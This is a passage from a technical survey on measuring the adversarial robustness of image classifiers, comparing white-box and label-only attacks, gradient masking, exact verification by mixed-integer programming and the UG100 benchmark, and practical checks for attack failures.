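Maho and colleagues report that the black-box figure is on average about 20 times the white-box one. They say the ratio drops to 4 for the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 10 for EfficientNet AdvProp, which was also trained on adversarial examples. Their published distances give an average ratio of 26, and 14 for AdvProp.

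The paper treats the two figures as two kinds of robustness, but its results and conclusion interpret them in opposite ways. In the results, white-box robustness indicates how close images are to the class boundaries, and black-box robustness indicates how complex those boundaries are. In the conclusion, black-box robustness indicates how far away the boundaries are, and white-box robustness indicates how curved they are.

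Both attacks look for the nearest error in the same norm, so both distances are upper bounds on the same quantity. The white-box result for the torchvision ResNet50 means that half of the correctly classified images have an adversarial example within 0.10. The decision boundary can't be 2.77 away from those images, so the second interpretation is wrong. Given the white-box result, the black-box result adds nothing to what we know about the typical distance, although SurFree may have found the nearer example for a few images.

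The white-box figure is the better estimate of distance, and the gap between it and SurFree's figure may reflect the shape of the decision boundary. SurFree's distance alone doesn't measure the boundary's complexity, because it combines the true distance with SurFree's error. The ratio of the two figures would be a better candidate, though it also depends on the attack and its query budget.

Maho and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the two figures, with some exceptions. In their table, the correlation is 0.87 over all 16 networks, but it falls to 0.06 without the adversarially trained ResNet50 and to −0.22 without both that network and AdvProp. With so few networks, this is weak evidence of any relationship.

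### Labels are enough if there are enough of them

An attack can find small perturbations from labels alone, even though a gap of 20 might suggest otherwise. Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, with the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and C&W on five networks. The Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 distance was at most 28% larger than the best gradient-based result on each network, and on CIFAR-10 it was 2% smaller.

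The Boundary Attack's median perturbation on its ResNet-50 was about 0.08 pixel levels in RoBIC's units, assuming the published scores use pixel values from 0 to 1. This is close to RoBIC's white-box figure of 0.10 for the torchvision ResNet50 and far below SurFree's 2.77. The two networks have different weights, and RoBIC's rounding to whole pixel levels may explain part of the difference. But the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, 240 times SurFree's limit.

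SurFree's plateau therefore shows where one search stopped improving, not the smallest distance an attack can find using only labels. Under the fifth rule in the table above, SurFree's entry for these networks should be "more than 5,000 queries", and a longer run might never match the white-box distance.

### Why adversarial training narrows the gap

*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) offers an explanation for the small ratio on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images but also flattens it. Decision-based attacks that estimate the direction of the boundary work better when it is nearly flat, because their estimates rely on that assumption.

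The comparison used an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, on images that both classify correctly. GeoDA, which relies explicitly on a flat boundary, found about the same distances as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but much smaller ones than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained network. DeepFool also did better on the adversarially trained network, where it needed a median of two iterations instead of four.

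Flatness is probably not the whole explanation. In the calculation above, 5,000 labels gave a distance 6.9 times too large even on a perfectly flat boundary, whereas the ratio for RoBIC's trained ResNet50 is only 3.9. SurFree may favor directions to which that network is especially sensitive. Alternatively, the white-box attack may have overestimated the distance, which would make the ratio too small.

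Rahmati and colleagues define a network's robustness gain as the distance on the trained network divided by the distance on the ordinary one. The gain was about 17 under DeepFool (3.618 against 0.209). It was lower under the three decision-based attacks but rose as they made more queries. In RoBIC's figures, the trained ResNet50's gain over the torchvision network is also higher under the white-box attack (26) than under SurFree (3.6).

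Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is much less effective against black-box attacks. This is right in relative terms for an attacker with few queries, because training raises the perturbation they need by a smaller factor. But that factor understates how far training moved the boundary, because attacks with few queries greatly overestimate the distance on the ordinary network. The measured gain rises with more queries, as we would expect when that error shrinks.

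The white-box gain of 17 is also uncertain, because it is a ratio of two upper bounds. The true gain is smaller if DeepFool overestimated distances on the trained network, as it did on the robust digit classifier in the first section.

### Gradient masking

White-box attacks find smaller perturbation distances than black-box attacks on most models, but only if the gradient is usable. A model's gradient can become unusable without any change to the model's decisions.

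In the linear example, the score of 5 can be read as the correct class's score minus the other class's. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067. Multiplying both class scores by 40 leaves the decision boundary unchanged but reduces that probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic can't store a number that small, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attack that sees only labels isn't affected, because the scaling doesn't change them.

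A better loss function can fix this problem. The gradient of the score difference is now (120, 160), which still points in the right direction, and the first-order distance estimate is still 200/200 = 1.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows that the scale of a network's class scores can make a gradient attack fail. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and let PGD find many more errors, without changing the model's predictions. The paper proposes a loss that rescaling doesn't affect. It takes the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients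 in two-class networks trained on voting data and traced them to floating-point precision. Two-class networks have no third-highest score, but a modified version of the loss solved the problem.

Zero gradients are the easiest form of gradient masking to notice. Nonzero gradients can also lead the search in the wrong direction, and the first sign of this may be that an attack with less information does better.

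### RayS against white-box attacks

Chen and Gu found this on three of five defended CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each network still classified correctly at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.031. PGD uses cross-entropy, and the column headed "PGD, score difference" shows the attack they label CW. Both PGD attacks ran for 100 steps. Square Attack uses class scores, and RayS uses only predicted labels.

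| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score difference | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 46.9 |

RayS came within 3.4 percentage points of the best white-box attack on the first two networks, but it found far more errors on the other three. PGD made the interpolation network look like the most robust of the five, but that network's accuracy at this perturbation size is at most 46.9%, below every result for the first two. All these accuracies are upper bounds, so a stronger attack could still lower those of the first two, but the results do show that PGD's ranking was unfounded.

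RayS had up to 40,000 queries per image, while 100 steps of PGD take 200, so the comparison can't show that RayS is more efficient. It is still valid evidence about the models, because an adversarial example counts however many queries it took to find. More PGD steps would probably not have closed the gap, since going from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points on each of the three networks. Restarts or a different loss might have done more, but Chen and Gu did not test restarts.

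The RayS paper attributes PGD's weaker results to its loss functions. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it can't distinguish a point where one wrong class is close to winning from a point where many wrong classes share the remaining probability. RayS instead compares directions by their distance to the boundary, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The feature scattering results support part of this explanation, because changing PGD's loss lowered accuracy by 15.6 points. But RayS lowered it by another 10.3, and on the interpolation network the change of loss accounts for only 6.4 of the 28.4 points between PGD and RayS. Square Attack uses scores without gradients, and its results are close to those of PGD with the same loss. Removing gradients therefore doesn't avoid the problem, much of which seems to lie in how the scores guide the search.

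### A check that works in one direction

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one proves that the white-box result overestimated robustness, but the opposite result proves much less. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores at random points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the others have no gradient masking.

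But SPSA used only 16 samples per gradient for most models. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the typical cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient is about 0.14. An attack this noisy could do worse than PGD even if PGD were also doing badly. The exception, where SPSA did better than PGD, is more informative than the other results because SPSA was the weaker attack.

Transfer attacks have the same limitation as a check. *Fluently Lying* (2026) says the main sign of obfuscated gradients (gradient masking) is that transfer attacks outperform white-box attacks. In its tests on an object detector, transfer attacks had almost no effect, while white-box attacks had a large one. The paper sensibly adds a second check, reporting that results changed steadily from 10 steps of PGD to 100 steps of APGD, as they should if the gradients are informative.

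In the reverse of gradient masking, a model can frustrate black-box searches although it has errors nearby that a gradient would reveal. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes several defenses that do this on purpose. One adds noise to each query, which disrupts gradient estimates. Another alters the scores to misdirect score-based attacks while keeping the model's accuracy. In a third case, image preprocessing that the attacker didn't know about made attacks seven times less effective, but attacks that accounted for it easily overcame it. A large black-box distance on such a model mostly reflects how hard the search is, and is very weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away.

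Brendel and colleagues add that some robust training methods surround each image with a plateau where the scores hardly change, so attacks can't rely on gradients or numerical estimates of them. A score-based attack is therefore a poor check for gradient masking on these models, and a label-only attack is better.

### Is there a fixed exchange rate?

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, give reasons to doubt that the number of queries needed to replace gradients with labels can be measured once and applied everywhere. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, because an attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the whole classifier.

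The attacker targets a two-class classifier. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training set. After querying the classifier for q labels, the attacker commits to a rule that changes every possible input by at most ε. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker cause, with probability at least 0.99 over random training sets, at least half of the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow.

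Their main theorem gives a lower bound, which we can derive by counting:

1. Each answer is yes or no, so q answers can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different rules.
2. Let s be the highest probability with which any single rule works against the trained classifier.
3. The attacker's chance of success is then at most 2^q · s.
4. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, this must be at least 1 − κ, which gives

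q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If no single rule works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 labels. By the same argument, the minimum would be two queries if each returned one of 1,000 labels, and one query if it returned a gradient, which contains millions of bits.

The bound depends heavily on the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke studied points on two parallel line segments, one for each class. An attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples to approach the maximum error rate against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. Two binary searches are enough to approximately locate the boundary of a linear classifier on the same task, regardless of the number of training examples.

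The theorem doesn't give the number of queries an estimator needs for one image, because its attacker has to produce a rule for all inputs and can't query the model again afterward, whereas an estimator uses its queries on a single input. The tasks are also artificial. But if the number of labels needed to replace one gradient varies even among these simple classifiers, there is no reason to expect it to be fixed on real networks.

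### Black-box attacks on strong defenses

Djilani and colleagues tested black-box attacks on ImageNet networks with much stronger defenses than most papers use. They used AutoAttack, an ensemble of FAB, Square Attack and two versions of APGD, as the reference. The table gives success rates in percent at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 4/255. SignFlip uses only the network's predicted labels.

| Defended network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
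|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

Square Attack's success rate is between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's, and SignFlip's is at most 10%. Judged by SignFlip alone, all five networks would look nearly perfect at this perturbation size. Yet on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network above, RayS caused 91% as many errors as PGD. RayS and SignFlip are different attacks, but image size probably matters too. CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many coordinates as standard-size ImageNet images, and Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries.

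Success rates at a small epsilon can also make a black-box attack look worse than distances do. A black-box attack that finds distances four times too large will miss almost every image whose true distance is only a little below epsilon, so RoBIC's ratio of 3.9 for an adversarially trained network is compatible with these low success rates.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable proxy for robustness to black-box attacks, but their results include an exception. An ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. This is probably because these attacks build their perturbations on ordinary networks, which resemble one part of the ensemble.

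The attacker's choice of substitute model matters just as much. BASES, which combines several substitutes and uses queries to weight them, fooled Swin-L on 1.3% of images with ordinary substitutes and 12.6% when the set included robust ones. On an undefended ResNet50, including robust substitutes lowered the success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. A single success rate therefore reflects the match between substitute and target as much as the strength of the attack.

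### Comparing attacks that have the same access

"Black-box" is too broad a category for fair comparisons. Suya and colleagues classify 164 attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quantity and quality of the attacker's initial data. They recommend comparing attacks only when these assumptions match.

Their test of ODS-RGF, an attack that uses substitute models, shows that its reported advantage over Square Attack came from the extra information those models provided. In the original evaluation, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, while Square Attack, which had no substitutes, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in a simple way. They first tried adversarial examples made on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images where these failed. This reduced its average to 117 queries with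 a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

A table comparing attacks at one level of access should also include the best attacks that need less access. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that reveals only the score of its top class, and found that SignFlip mostly did better even though it doesn't use the score. White-box evaluations should likewise include a label-only attack such as RayS.

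### A protocol for each question

To estimate how robust a model is:

1. Run at least one strong minimum-norm white-box attack, and repeat it with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
2. Run a label-only attack designed for the same norm on the same images. If it is too slow for all of them, use a random subset.
3. Confirm each adversarial example with a forward pass, and keep the smallest distance for each image, whichever attack found it.
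4. Report how often the label-only attack found the smaller distance. If this happens on more than a few images, suspect the gradients and try restarts, other losses, or a white-box search that begins from the label-only attack's adversarial example.
5. Report forward and backward passes separately. There is no need to convert one into the other, because cost doesn't affect which distance is the better estimate.

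To estimate what an attacker must pay:

1. State what the target returns for each query, and which data and substitute models the attacker has.
2. Include every strong attack that this access permits, and give all of them the same substitutes.
3. Set the query limits in advance. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks often send up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, so the realistic limit for a monitored service may be the point at which it detects the attack.
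4. Report the distance reached at each limit, or the number of queries needed to reach a stated distance, and include the failed runs. Give the attacker's own computing time separately.
5. Show the smallest known white-box distance next to the results. The ratio between the two shows how much larger a perturbation the attacker has to accept for lack of access, and it applies only to that attack and that query limit.

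## Checking whether the distances are close to the true minimum

Comparing estimators shows which one finds smaller distances, but even the best may be far from the true minimum. To measure the error, an evaluator needs the exact minimum distance, or a proof that no adversarial example exists within some smaller distance than the one found.

### Why agreement proves little

Estimators that search in similar ways can make the same mistake. For example, suppose a network has one input coordinate, and changing the original input by δ gives the score

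4 − 2δ − 12·ReLU(−δ − 0.5),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At δ = 0 the score is 4, and the gradient shows that moving right lowers it. DeepFool, DDN, FMN and PGD without a random start all follow this gradient and find the boundary at δ = 2. Moving left raises the score at first, but beyond δ = −0.5 it falls steeply and reaches zero at δ = −1. The true distance is therefore 1, and four attacks agree on an answer twice as large. The attack frontier for these four would also be 2, since it contains only what its pool has found.

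*SoundnessBench* (2024) shows that strong attacks can all miss the same errors in larger networks too. It trains networks to misclassify chosen points near certain inputs, and keeps the cases where strong attacks find no error in the surrounding region. Of its 26 networks, 22 have at least seven of these hidden adversarial examples, which tend to be hard to find because they lie very close to the decision boundary. Because the errors are planted, the benchmark doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary networks.

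### Exact distances by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program minimizes a quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form because each unit is linear once we know whether it is on or off. Let z be a unit's input, with limits l < 0 < u, and let h be its output. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

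h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0 when a = 0, and force h to equal z and z to be at least 0 when a = 1. The solver finds the minimal ℓ∞ distance by minimizing t, subject to these constraints for every unit, a change of at most t in each coordinate, and a score of at most zero.

The example network has one unit, so there are only two cases.

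| Switch | Range of δ | Score | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | −0.5 or more | 4 − 2δ | δ = 2 |
| 1 (on) | −0.5 or less | 10 + 10δ | δ = −1 |

The solver compares the two and returns 1. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking them all. They fix some switches, which defines a group of cases, and let the other switches take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its answer is never larger than the true minimum for the group. If that answer is larger than the distance to a known adversarial example, the solver can discard the whole group.

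An attack can narrow the range the solver has to search. Since the attacks above found an error at distance 2, the solver only has to consider δ between −2 and 2. If the range were −0.5 to 0.5, the unit could never turn on and would need no switch. Larger ranges leave more units undecided, so distances are usually harder to compute for inputs far from the boundary.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

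Marro and Lombardi prove hardness by turning a logic problem into a classifier. The problem, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In simplified form, the construction is:

1. Give each variable one input coordinate. Set every coordinate of the original input to 1/2 and allow ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/2, which can reach every combination of 0s and 1s.
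2. Build the conditions from ReLU units. If a and b are 0 or 1, then 1 − a means "not a", ReLU(a + b − 1) means "a and b", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) means "a or b".
3. Make the network predict one class when all the conditions hold and another class when they don't.

If the original input counts as a failed combination, an adversarial example exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution. A fast method that always found the minimal distance would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, which no known method does. The full proof also covers inputs between 0 and 1.

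A single forward pass can confirm an adversarial example, so deciding whether one exists within a given distance is in NP. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and no known kind of proof is always short and quick to check. Verifying an upper bound on the minimum distance therefore takes little compute, while verifying a lower bound can take a great deal.

### Bracketing the true distance

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes two ways verifiers handle this difficulty. Some approximate the network's behavior, while complete verifiers give an exact answer but need more computation. An approximate verifier can still give a certified lower bound on the true distance, which then lies between that bound and the smallest distance an attack has found.

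The simplest approximation bounds each part of the score separately. In the example, if δ is between −r and r, the term −2δ is at least −2r. For r above 0.5, the ReLU output is at most r − 0.5. The score is therefore at least

4 − 2r − 12(r − 0.5) = 10 − 14r,

which is positive when r is below 5/7, or 0.714. This bound is lower than the true distance of 1 because it combines the worst value of −2δ, at δ = r, with the worst value of the ReLU term, at δ = −r. No single input has both.

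A complete verifier can narrow the bracket by binary search, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) do in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Each call to the verifier may have a time limit.

| Step | Result | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attacks | Adversarial example at 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Bound each term | None within 0.714 | 0.714 to 2 |
| Verify at 1.357 | Adversarial example exists | 0.714 to 1.357 |
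| Verify at 1.036 | Adversarial example exists | 0.714 to 1.036 |
| Verify at 0.875 | None exists | 0.875 to 1.036 |
| Verify at 0.955 | Time runs out | 0.875 to 1.036 |

The true distance is between 0.875 and 1.036, so the attacks' answer of 2 is 93% to 129% too high. An estimate of 1.02 would be at most 17% too high. The time-out means only that the verifier did not finish, so the evaluator shouldn't count it as a proof of robustness or as an error. To lose less time to time-outs, Bosman and colleagues test several perturbation sizes in parallel and stop any run that another result makes unnecessary.

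Published results can also be combined to bound the true distance from both sides. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* includes an MNIST network with a certificate for 94.2% of images at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. The paper's own attack, BB, reduced the network's accuracy to 69.5% at 0.15, so at least 94.2 − 69.5 = 24.7% of images must have a true distance between 0.1 and 0.15. This figure is approximate because the attack ran on a sample of 1,000 images. The same certificate gives a much looser bound for ℓ2. A perturbation's ℓ2 size is at least its ℓ∞ size, so 0.1 is also a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance, but BB's median ℓ2 distance was 1.62.

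The lower bound must be proven, not estimated. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) notes that one widely known estimate of the lower bound was often higher than a known upper bound, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Verifiers can also have bugs, which SoundnessBench is designed to catch by planting adversarial examples and checking whether a verifier wrongly reports that there are none.

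### UG100: attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by attacks with exact ℓ∞ distances on 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used three small architectures per dataset, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, and trained each in three ways. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver, and limited each main run to two hours.

The pool consisted of six attacks and uniform random noise, and they kept the closest adversarial example that any of the seven found. They tried "strong" settings, with up to 5,000 steps per run, and "balanced" settings that used less compute, with 200 steps for most iterative attacks. The table shows how far the mean distance exceeded the exact mean, averaged over nine networks per dataset.

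| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| BB | 18.5% | 18.7% | 509% | 50.6% |
| C&W | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 522% | 1,207% | 1,618% |
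| Whole pool | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |

The pool was much more accurate than its best member because different attacks did best on different images. BB contributed the most on MNIST, where leaving it out of the strong pool raised the error from 4.09% to 6.76%, even though BB's own error was 18.5%. Leaving out either uniform noise or the fast gradient sign method changed nothing. With the strong settings, the pool's absolute error was less than one pixel level (1/255) on 79.8% of MNIST images and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images.

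The balanced pool did about as well as the strong pool with far less computation. It took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the strong pool and exact solver together took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs. On CIFAR-10, the balanced pool was slightly more accurate, so more steps did not help there.

Attacks overestimated distances more on adversarially trained networks, and with the strong pool this was true of all six architectures. The largest gap was on the third MNIST architecture, where the error was 4.5% after standard training and 8.8% after adversarial training. Comparing these two networks by attack distance would therefore exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training by about 4%.

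Marro and Lombardi also found that attack distances predict exact ones with an average R² of at least 0.99 on both datasets. They suggest correcting the overestimate with a fitted line. But fitting the line requires exact distances, and the corrected figure is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The correction can also be unreliable for extreme cases. On one MNIST network, a line meant to lie above 99% of the true distances lay above only 90% of them in cross-validation.

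### Error and the number of model calls

Marro and Lombardi tested three further settings, Fast-100, Fast-1k and Fast-10k, to see how much accuracy an attack loses with fewer calls to the model. The numbers are limits on these calls. For BIM, they divide as follows:

| Setting | Perturbation sizes tried | Steps at each size | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fast-1k | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
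| Fast-10k | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |

BIM's limits correspond to about 200, 2,000 and 20,000 queries, counting both forward and backward passes. The paper plots the errors on logarithmic axes and gives no table of values, so the curves can only be compared roughly. Its main conclusion is that DeepFool gives adequate results in very few calls, although it isn't the strongest attack. This fits the CIFAR-10 results above, where DeepFool had the smallest error of any single attack, but on MNIST its error was about twice that of BIM or PGD.

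The test leaves out BB and C&W because the number of calls they make depends on how many inputs they attack at once. The pools that came within 4% of the exact distance contained both attacks, so the test can't show how many queries a pool needs to get that close.

### How far the UG100 result extends

UG100 shows that a varied pool of ordinary attacks can come within a few percent of the true distance, but only for networks that an exact solver can handle. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. Even so, the CIFAR-10 networks were only 32% to 56% accurate. These networks have one or two hidden layers, and a deeper network may have more places where a gradient search can get stuck. The results also cover only ℓ∞, and attacks can perform very differently in other norms.

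The averages exclude the 11.95% of MNIST cases and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver didn't prove its answer optimal. On one CIFAR-10 network, it proved optimality in only 56% of cases. The excluded cases may well be harder for attacks too. If the pool's error on them were 20%, and their distances were otherwise typical, the overall error would rise to about 6% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. An evaluator repeating the study could include these cases by reporting the solver's lower bound and the attack's distance as the limits between which the true minimum lies.

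### Verification on larger networks and in other norms

Recent verifiers handle harder cases than UG100's solver, but they don't provide exact distances for the networks in most attack comparisons. Bosman and colleagues obtained certified distances for 12 widely used MNIST networks. They found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They also note that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

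Verifiers can certify somewhat larger networks at very small perturbation sizes. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) certified 651 of 768 images on an adversarially trained network with 311,000 neurons, in a median time of 11.7 seconds. But the perturbation size was 1/500, or about half a pixel level. Pixels in a stored image can change only by whole levels, so these certificates don't rule out any adversarial example that could be saved as an image file.

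For ℓ0, *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies whether changing a few pixels can cause an error. It settled 99.8% of cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per case. A 28 by 28 image has about 80 million possible sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* tested its largest network and its CIFAR-10 network only with three pixels.

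*E-Globe* (2026) compares PGD with a tighter method on 100 CIFAR-10 images, but it measures the lowest score margin within a fixed perturbation size, not the minimum distance. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image, and its optimality gap often exceeded 0.2, while E-Globe's stayed below 0.005. These gaps don't measure the error in PGD's distances, though missing the lowest margin can cause errors in a search over epsilon, as described earlier.

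Evaluators who want to try a verifier can start with the annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 competition ran tools from eight teams on equal-cost hardware, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A practical approach is to run the verifier on a random sample of inputs and report the resulting brackets next to the attack distances for the full set.

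### Practical checks

When neither exact distances nor useful lower bounds are available, an evaluator can still look for signs that an attack has failed.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unlimited perturbation size | 100% success | A bad starting point, wrong settings or broken code |
| Run the attack for longer | No input's distance rises | Bad step sizes, or code that returns the last point instead of the best |
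| Round, reload and test every example | Still misclassified, valid and at the stated distance | An example too close to the boundary, or a mistake in pixel scaling |
| Restart from different points | Similar distances | A search that gets stuck in different places |
| Run a different kind of attack | No much smaller distances | A weakness in the first method, such as gradient masking |
| Compare with a certified lower bound | No distance below it | A bug in the verifier, the attack or the distance calculation |

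In tests by Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with no limit on perturbation size, Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images, depending on the norm. The algorithm itself is probably not the cause, because Marro and Lombardi also used Foolbox's BB and it succeeded on almost every image. They allowed up to 1,000 directions and 1,000 steps to find a starting point. The models and other settings also differed, but the contrast is a reason to check the starting point before concluding that the attack is weak.

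A check on whether more queries reduce the distances should use separate runs of different lengths and compare the distances they return for each input. In UG100, BB's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 51% with the balanced settings to 509% with the strong ones. The strong version took 25 times as many steps, but its initial step size was 100 times smaller. If the step size stayed constant in both runs, the strong version could move only a quarter as far in total, so it probably stopped long before reaching the nearest part of the boundary.

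BIM had a similar problem. Its strong settings allowed 5,000 steps of 0.00001, which can change a pixel by at most 0.05. It succeeded on 92% of CIFAR-10 images with these settings and on all of them with the balanced settings. A longer run is therefore a useful check only if its steps can add up to the necessary distance.

The evaluator should round and save each adversarial example, load it again, and recompute its class and distance. If the evaluation is of the continuous problem, the evaluator should report both the rounded and full-precision results.

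**Restarts.** In the one-coordinate example, a random start between −2 and 2 has a 37.5% chance of landing left of −0.5, where the gradient leads to the nearer boundary. The chance that five starts all miss it is 0.625⁵, or about 10%. In a high-dimensional image, the region that leads to the nearest error may be so small that hundreds of restarts miss it. *Less is more*, a study of the components of AutoAttack, finds that the benefit of random starts may vary with the model's architecture, so this check needs repeating for each model.

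**A second method.** The most useful second attack is one that searches differently, as BB does from C&W and DDN. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* tuned all three attacks extensively and reports these median ℓ2 distances:

| Network | C&W | DDN | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defense | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
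| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the first network, DDN's distance was half of C&W's but still 38% above BB's. An evaluator who had tried only C&W and DDN might have taken DDN's 1.59 as the true minimum. The close agreement on the distillation and CIFAR-10 networks is more reassuring because the methods differ, but it does not prove that the distances are close to the minimum.

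### Crashes and silent errors

Cinà and colleagues describe three coding errors that stop attacks from running correctly:

- The original BB code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if any image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can go outside the bounds of an array during projection.

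One image without a valid starting point can crash a whole batch and remove it from the results. If each image had a 1% chance of this problem, a batch of 128 would run without a crash only 0.99¹²⁸ = 28% of the time. Evaluators should rerun failed batches one image at a time and record any image that still fails. A script that skips failed batches would leave images out of the comparison, possibly the hardest ones.

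Silent errors are more dangerous because they produce plausible distances. Marro and Lombardi had to modify five of their seven attacks so that they returned the closest adversarial example found. An evaluator can catch many such errors by testing the code on a problem with a known answer. On the linear classifier from the first section, a minimum-norm attack should return distances just above 5/4 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 5/7 for ℓ∞. A smaller distance means the code measures distance incorrectly or accepts an invalid example, while a much larger one means the search is failing even on a straight boundary. The evaluator can then run the attack on UG100, which includes exact adversarial examples for comparison.

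## Dividing a query budget among several estimators

An evaluator can run several estimators on the same input and keep the smallest distance any of them finds. Each distance is an upper bound, so the smallest one is the best estimate available. But each estimator uses queries, so the evaluator has to decide how many to give each one.

### What a combination gains

In the five-input example, taking the smaller distance for each input gives a mean of 2.4, compared with 2.8 for A alone and 2.6 for B alone, counting B's failure as 6.

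The size of the gain depends on the model. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for robustness benchmarks, runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, FAB aimed at the same nine, and Square Attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports how many CIFAR-10 test images each attack left correctly classified at an ℓ∞ size of about 8/255. These are the percentages for three of the defended networks:

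| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| 2 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
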